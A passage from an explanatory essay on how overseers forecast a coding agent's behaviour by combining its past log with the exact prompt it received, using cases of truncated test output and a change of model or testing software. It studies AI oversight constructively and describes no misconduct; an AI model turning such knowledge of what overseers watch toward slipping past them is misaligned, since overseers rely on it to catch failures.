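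For an agent that does the same sort of work every day, a matched position alone is unlikely to give better forecasts than the agent's track record. The Vicki experiment indicates that combining the two can improve forecasts a good deal, because past runs show how the agent responds to what it observes, and the current prompt shows what it is observing now. An overseer might know from the log that the agent usually changes the first file named in an error message, but she needs the excerpt the agent received to know that the file will be tax.py.

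Knowing the agent's position can also correct what she learns from the record. Suppose she sees the repair with Ontario's rate in the log and doesn't know about the missing lines. The error seems as strange as the baby-food answer, and she may stop giving the agent any work on taxes. If she reads what the agent received, she finds that the harness had cut the warning. The next failure is then as likely to involve shipping costs as taxes, provided the test output is long and the cause is in the middle of it. One failure is little evidence in either case, but she would now know to watch for long test output rather than tax work.

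A track record is least reliable just after something has changed. When the company installs a new model, the old model's habits may no longer apply, and reading the prompt doesn't help, because the prompt is the same and the policy is different. The obvious remedy is to run the new model on old tickets. When the model stays the same and its surroundings change, the difference appears in the prompt. Suppose the agent has resolved 80% of its tickets, and the company then switches to testing software that prints three times as much. A forecast based on the log would still be 80% for each of the next 20 tickets. An engineer who reads what the agent would see for those 20 might find six in which the line that identifies the fault no longer reaches it. She couldn't predict what the agent would do with those six, but the company would know to test them on a copy of the program before letting the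 agent work on the real one.
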